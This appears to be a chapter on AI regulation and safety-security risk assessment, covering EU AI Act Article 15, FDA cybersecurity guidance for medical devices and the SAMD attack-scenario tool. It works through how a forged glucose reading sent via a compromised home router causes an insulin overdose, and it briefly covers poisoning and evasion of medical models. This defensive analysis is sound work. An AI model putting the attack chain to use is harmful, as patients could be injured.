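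Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, technical measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that poison training data or pre-trained components, use inputs designed to cause a mistake, compromise confidentiality or exploit model flaws.

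The article thus makes adversarial patterns a cybersecurity matter for the systems it covers, even when nobody breaks into the system. The automotive standards leave this question open. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a 2025 analysis, explains the research distinction behind the two paragraphs. Non-adversarial robustness often concerns changes in the data a model receives after training, while adversarial factors can affect the model, its inputs or its training data.

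The article sets no numerical thresholds. A provider must reach an "appropriate" level and declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article does not expressly require the provider to declare accuracy under attack. A provider could therefore state the accuracy on ordinary images and argue that the accuracy under attack belongs in its internal documents. The Commission is supposed to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which might make such omissions harder to defend.

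The phrase "unauthorised third parties" also leaves some doubt about whether insiders are covered. The mechanic who loads altered weights with a legitimate tool is authorised to use the tool but not to load those weights. An employee who deletes labels is more clearly covered, because the list of technical measures includes attacks on training data regardless of who carries them out.

### Which products the duty reaches, and when

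Most of the EU AI Act does not apply to cars. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and restated which parts of the Act apply to products in Section B of its Annex I, which include vehicles. Only the classification rule, a new article on real-world testing and the Act's closing provisions generally apply to these products, so Article 15 does not bind the carmaker directly. Corresponding requirements are to be added to the laws for each sector in due course, and the AI Act had already amended the main vehicle approval regulations, 2018/858 and 2019/2144, to allow for this. Until the Commission writes such requirements into vehicle rules, the carmaker's duties for the example car come from type approval and its cybersecurity regulations.

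For other high-risk systems the Omnibus postponed the start:

| Kind of system | Example | Original date | Present date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses in Annex III | Safety component in road traffic management | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components in products under Annex I | Component of a lift that needs third-party assessment | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, ties the later date to Section A of Annex I, which fits the exclusion of vehicles. A city that uses a learned camera system to hold the traffic lights while people cross would probably have to meet Article 15 from December 2027, eight months before most product makers. If a pattern on a coat misled both the traffic lights and a car waiting at them, the law could then apply to the lights, but only engineering standards to the car.

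The European Union gives the late arrival of harmonised standards as one reason for the delay. The Commission requests these standards from the European standards bodies and cites them in the Official Journal. If a provider follows one, its system is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The Omnibus calls for the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time for the new dates, and for standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of existing product laws. Guidelines for makers of products under Annex I are due by 1 August 2027. In the meantime, ISO/PAS 8800 and TR 5469 are useful sources of methods, but following them does not create the same legal presumption.

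Some providers can also meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on products with digital elements. A high-risk AI system that meets that law's essential cybersecurity requirements counts as meeting this part of Article 15, but only as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers the Article 15 requirements. If the traffic light supplier's declaration covers passwords and signed updates but contains no evidence on misleading images, the supplier should not rely on it for the coat. The rule does not extend to accuracy or robustness against accidental errors, and the Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to cars.

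The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so Article 15 will no longer apply directly to the forklift's maker. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. Until the machinery rules have their own AI standards, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act.

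## Cybersecurity in the risk management of AI medical devices

The car standards require safety and security teams to communicate but don't specify what information they must share. For medical devices, the FDA goes further and asks manufacturers to explain how they move security risks into the safety assessment. In an insulin dosing system, for example, a meter measures the blood glucose of a patient with diabetes and sends the readings through a phone to a learned model in the cloud, which calculates a dose for the insulin pump.

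### From hazard to harm in ISO 14971

ISO 14971, the international standard for risk management of medical devices, describes how a hazard leads to harm through a hazardous situation. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to the hazard. Harm is the resulting injury or damage. Insulin, for example, is a hazard. The hazardous situation arises when a patient receives more than the body needs, and harm follows if blood glucose falls too far before anyone notices. The hazards in the car examples, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian, are closer to what ISO 14971 calls hazardous situations.

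Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Manufacturers often split the probability in two:

P(harm) = P₁ · P₂

P₁ is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P₂ is the probability that it then leads to harm. If a faulty meter causes one overdose in 1,000 patient-years, and one overdose in 50 causes a seizure, it causes one seizure in 50,000 patient-years. The standard sets no limit for acceptable risk, so the manufacturer has to define and justify its own.

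### A separate security assessment

The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body, has published two documents on managing security risks alongside the ISO 14971 safety process. *Principles for medical device security* (AAMI, 2023), known as TIR57, offers guidance. AAMI first published it in 2016 and has since reaffirmed it. *Standard for medical device security* (AAMI, 2023), known as SW96, sets requirements. According to TechNation, SW96 was the first consensus standard with specific security requirements for a product's whole life cycle. The FDA has recognised it (Todd, 2024).

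The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) refers manufacturers to both documents. This February 2026 guidance makes only minor changes to the previous version, according to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026). Its recommendations are not binding, but since March 2023 US law has required makers of software devices that can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats to submit security information, including a list of software components.

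The FDA recommends separate safety and security risk assessments because the possible harms and the factors that determine risk may differ. The manufacturer should submit its method for transferring security risks into the safety assessment, along with its scoring method and acceptance criteria. The manufacturer should also check that safety controls do not create new security risks, and that security controls do not create new safety risks. This approach is close to Johnson's independent co-assurance, except that a regulator can inspect the link between the two assessments.

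### Exploitability in place of probability

The FDA separates security risk assessment from safety risk assessment because the likelihood of a security incident cannot be estimated from historical data or modelling. Analysts instead rate how easy an attack would be, as in a TARA. The FDA calls this exploitability.

Before a device goes on sale, its maker can either assume the worst case and add controls, or justify a less severe rating for the device's whole life. The FDA expects exploitability to rise over time, so if a penetration tester can exploit a weakness today, attackers will probably find it easier to exploit later. Breier and Hou recommend rating the follower with published tools for the same reason. The FDA also suggests assuming that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop and replay messages.

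Exploitability replaces only the first part of the calculation. After an insulin overdose, the body reacts the same way whether a fault or an attacker caused it, so clinical data can still inform P₂. But an attacker can choose a night when the patient is asleep and alone, so a P₂ estimated from accidental overdoses may be too low for attacks.

Under the FDA's 2016 guidance on devices already in use, manufacturers compare exploitability with the severity of patient harm in a matrix to decide whether the risk is "controlled" (acceptable) or "uncontrolled", as the National Law Review explains. The severity scale has five categories that the guidance takes from ISO 14971, according to the consultancy RegDesk.

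### Risks that harm no patient

The FDA's 2016 guidance does not count the loss of confidential information, such as when someone copies a patient's glucose records without changing them, as patient harm. The guidance still recommends protecting such information, and privacy law may require it. The FDA typically treats a device change made solely to prevent such a loss as an enhancement. Its assessment of safety and effectiveness does not cover business or reputational risks.

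These risks stay in the security assessment, where the manufacturer can judge them by other criteria. The security team still has to check whether a leak could contribute to an injury. A patient's stolen glucose records could help an attacker choose a false reading that looks normal for that patient, and a stolen access key could let the attacker send it.

Loss of availability belongs in the safety assessment because the FDA counts delayed or denied care as a safety risk. The FDA gives the example of a 2020 ransomware attack on a German hospital, after which patients had to go to another hospital.

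### Forged glucose readings

A common formula for correcting high blood glucose shows what a false reading can do. A learned model would use more information, but the effect would be similar:

dose = (reading − target) / s

Here s is the amount by which one unit of insulin lowers the patient's glucose. Suppose the true value is G and an attacker adds x to the reading. The dose then lowers glucose by G + x − target, so the patient ends up at

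G − (G + x − target) = target − x

The patient's glucose ends up below the target by the amount the attacker added. If the target and the true value are both 110 mg/dL and the attacker forges a reading of 170, glucose falls to about 50. Doctors regard values below 54 as clinically serious. A reading of 170 is ordinary after a meal, so a check for impossible values would not flag it.

The same chain also covers an accidental cause:

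| Step | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the chain | Sugar on the patient's finger raises the reading | Someone changes the reading on its way to the cloud |
| Estimate | P₁, from meter tests and user reports | Exploitability of the meter, router, phone and cloud connection |
| Hazardous situation | Patient receives too much insulin | Patient receives too much insulin |
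| Harm | Low blood glucose, possibly seizure, coma or death | Low blood glucose, possibly seizure, coma or death |
| Specific control | Wash hands and repeat the test | Meter signs every reading |

A maximum dose set in the pump would limit the harm from both causes and from model errors. But if one unit lowers the patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, the forged reading adds only 1.2 units, and a limit low enough to block that increase would also block ordinary treatment. Checking glucose with a second, unconnected meter before a correction dose would help more, but it is more work for the patient.

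The signature needs a safety review too. If the system rejects every unsigned reading and stops the insulin, an attacker can deny treatment by blocking the meter's signal, and a patient who depends on insulin can become seriously ill within hours. The system needs a safe fallback, such as an alarm and a steady dose that the doctor has set in advance.

### What SAMD automates

Finding every route to a forged reading is laborious because the meter, phone, router and pump may come from different companies. Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, automate part of this search. Their tool follows STPA-Sec and concentrates on false data that reaches a medical model in use. An analyst supplies a diagram and description of the system and the likely attacks on its type of model. The tool then works in three stages:

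1. Two language-processing models extract the technologies, such as Wi-Fi or Android, from the device's documents. The tool discards any term that does not appear in the text.
2. It retrieves the ten most recent entries for each technology from a public database of vulnerabilities. A language model decides whether an attacker could use each one to inject false data.
3. For each remaining vulnerability, a language model writes an attack scenario in five stages, from reconnaissance to the effect on the patient.

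The researchers tried it on five devices that the FDA had cleared:

| Device | What it does | Vulnerabilities the tool selected | Confirmed by hand | Scenarios judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-Nav | Recommends insulin doses | 9 | 4 | 100% |
| ABMD | Measures bone density in CT scans | 8 | 6 | 100% |
| IDx-DR | Detects eye disease caused by diabetes | 22 | 17 | 76.5% |
| KIDScore D3 | Assesses embryos | 1 | 1 | 100% |
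| Oxehealth Vital Signs | Measures pulse and breathing from video | 17 | 8 | 100% |

The tool found all 30 technologies named in the documents and added no false ones, for a reported precision of 100%. This result measures how well the tool identifies technologies in documents, but manufacturers keep many technologies confidential. The documents for KIDScore D3 named only two, so the single vulnerability found does not show that the device is secure. A manufacturer could give the tool more complete documents.

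Precision for vulnerabilities was 63.2% (36 of 57). To check for missed vulnerabilities, the researchers reviewed 22 of the 108 entries the tool had rejected and found none relevant. By a standard statistical calculation, up to about 12 of the 108 could still be relevant. The search stops at the ten most recent entries, so this check did not cover older ones. The filter also excludes vulnerabilities that only disclose information or only interrupt service, so the tool would not look for an attack that blocks the meter and stops the treatment.

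The 95.3% figure for attack scenarios is the plain average of the five devices' scores, so the one scenario for KIDScore D3 counts as much as the 17 for IDx-DR. Across all five devices, 32 of the 36 scenarios passed, or 89%. The researchers had removed the irrelevant vulnerabilities by hand before this stage. If the tool had written a scenario for each of the 57 vulnerabilities it selected, the same 32 would have made up 56%.

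Two other language models checked whether each step of these scenarios fitted the device's description and the vulnerability, and both had to accept every step. In an earlier comparison of models, people checked a sample of five scenarios and found 96.2% of the chosen model's steps correct. Nobody carried out the attacks on a device, so the figures show only that the scenarios are plausible.

The gain in speed is easier to accept. Hallajiyan and colleagues estimate that the work for IDx-DR would take 5.5 hours by hand and about three minutes with the tool. They recommend a final human review because mistakes could injure patients. At their rate of two minutes per entry, checking the tool's 22 selections would take another 44 minutes, plus time to read the scenarios.

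### What recalls and incident reports add

*Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider framework that includes an earlier version of this tool. The framework combines a diagram of the device and its connections with vulnerability databases, FDA recalls and adverse event reports. Analysts use past incidents to trace how wrong data led to harm, then ask how someone could cause the same sequence on purpose.

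Researchers found more than 1,460 adverse event reports from 2015 to 2024 for devices with learned components. About 92% described malfunctions and 7.8% injuries. Poor or inaccurate inputs and false negative results made up about 60.7% of the reported problems. Recalls of conventional insulin pumps show that security weaknesses reach patients' homes. One recall, in the FDA's most serious class, concerned a potential vulnerability in remote controllers and affected over 90,000 users. Another covered more than 64,000 pumps because an unauthorised person nearby might be able to connect wirelessly and change the insulin delivery.

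Such data cannot supply the missing probability of an attack, because users and manufacturers write the reports in their own words, often without knowing the cause, and a forged reading would probably look like a faulty meter. The reports are more useful for the second half of the chain, from a wrong reading to its effect on the patient, which they describe whatever the cause.

For d-Nav, the tool produced a nine-step scenario. The attacker enters the patient's home network through a known flaw in the Wi-Fi router, changes the readings in transit between the meter and the cloud, and causes an insulin overdose. In the sixth step, the attacker extracts information from the model to calculate which false value to insert, but the attacker has already inserted that value in the fifth step. If the model behaves roughly like the correction formula, the attacker could skip that calculation, and the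 attack would be easier than the scenario implies. An analyst should correct such details before rating exploitability.

### Poisoning, evasion and the FDA's draft on AI

The FDA's current cybersecurity guidance applies its general security objectives, such as authenticity and availability, to devices containing AI. A separate draft from January 2025 covers threats specific to AI. Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* lists data poisoning and model theft among them. Mitra and colleagues also list evasion, data leakage, and attacks that cause overfitting, bias or drift. These last three problems also occur without an attacker, so the safety team has to consider them anyway.

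The draft does not yet represent the FDA's expectations. The FDA's agenda lists the final version among its lower-priority topics, and Blue Goat Cyber, a security company, stresses that the proposals are not current requirements. A manufacturer can still use the list as prompts for its threat model.

In the glucose system, evasion could be a series of readings that each look normal but together lead the model to a harmful dose. Poisoning becomes possible if the company retrains the model on data that users upload, since an attacker could create accounts and submit false histories. A poisoned update could endanger everyone who uses the model, not just one patient as a forged reading does. As with the poisoned medical language models, good average scores would not rule out poisoning. If the company retrains the model under a predetermined change control plan, it can include checks on the source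 of the data in the protocol.

### Who answers for a system that patients assemble

A carmaker chooses the camera, radar and controller and tests them together. Hallajiyan and colleagues point out that patients or clinics often complete a medical system after the sale, by connecting devices from several companies, and usually lack security expertise. This is also a deliberate policy, since the FDA has created categories for insulin pumps, glucose sensors and dosing software that can work with other makers' products. Each party controls only part of the route that a forged reading takes:

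| Party | What it controls | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Meter's manufacturer | Meter and its wireless link | Sign readings and repair flaws |
| Dosing software's manufacturer | Model, dose limits and list of supported meters | Reject unsigned readings and drop unsafe meters |
| Clinic | Prescription, and the network on its premises | Choose supported devices and isolate them |
| Patient | Phone and home router | Install updates and respond to alarms |

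The FDA calls cybersecurity a shared responsibility, but asks manufacturers to assess each device within the larger system and to plan for the least secure network they expect. For the glucose system, the dosing software's manufacturer must therefore include the home router in its analysis, even though the patient owns it. Hallajiyan and colleagues add that the manufacturer may be liable for harm from manipulated inputs, because its system makes the clinical decision.

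The manufacturer may pass some risk to users only after assessing the risk and explaining it to them. It also has to consider whether patients can do what is asked of them. Telling patients to keep their routers updated is a weak control if they don't know how, or if the router's maker has stopped issuing updates.

The same difficulty arises when the manufacturer stops supporting the meter. If the dosing software stops accepting the meter, some patients lose automatic dosing until they get a new one, but continuing to accept it leaves newly discovered flaws unpatched. The FDA asks manufacturers to plan for the end of support. The plan for this system should include a withdrawal date for the meter and the name of the replacement's supplier.
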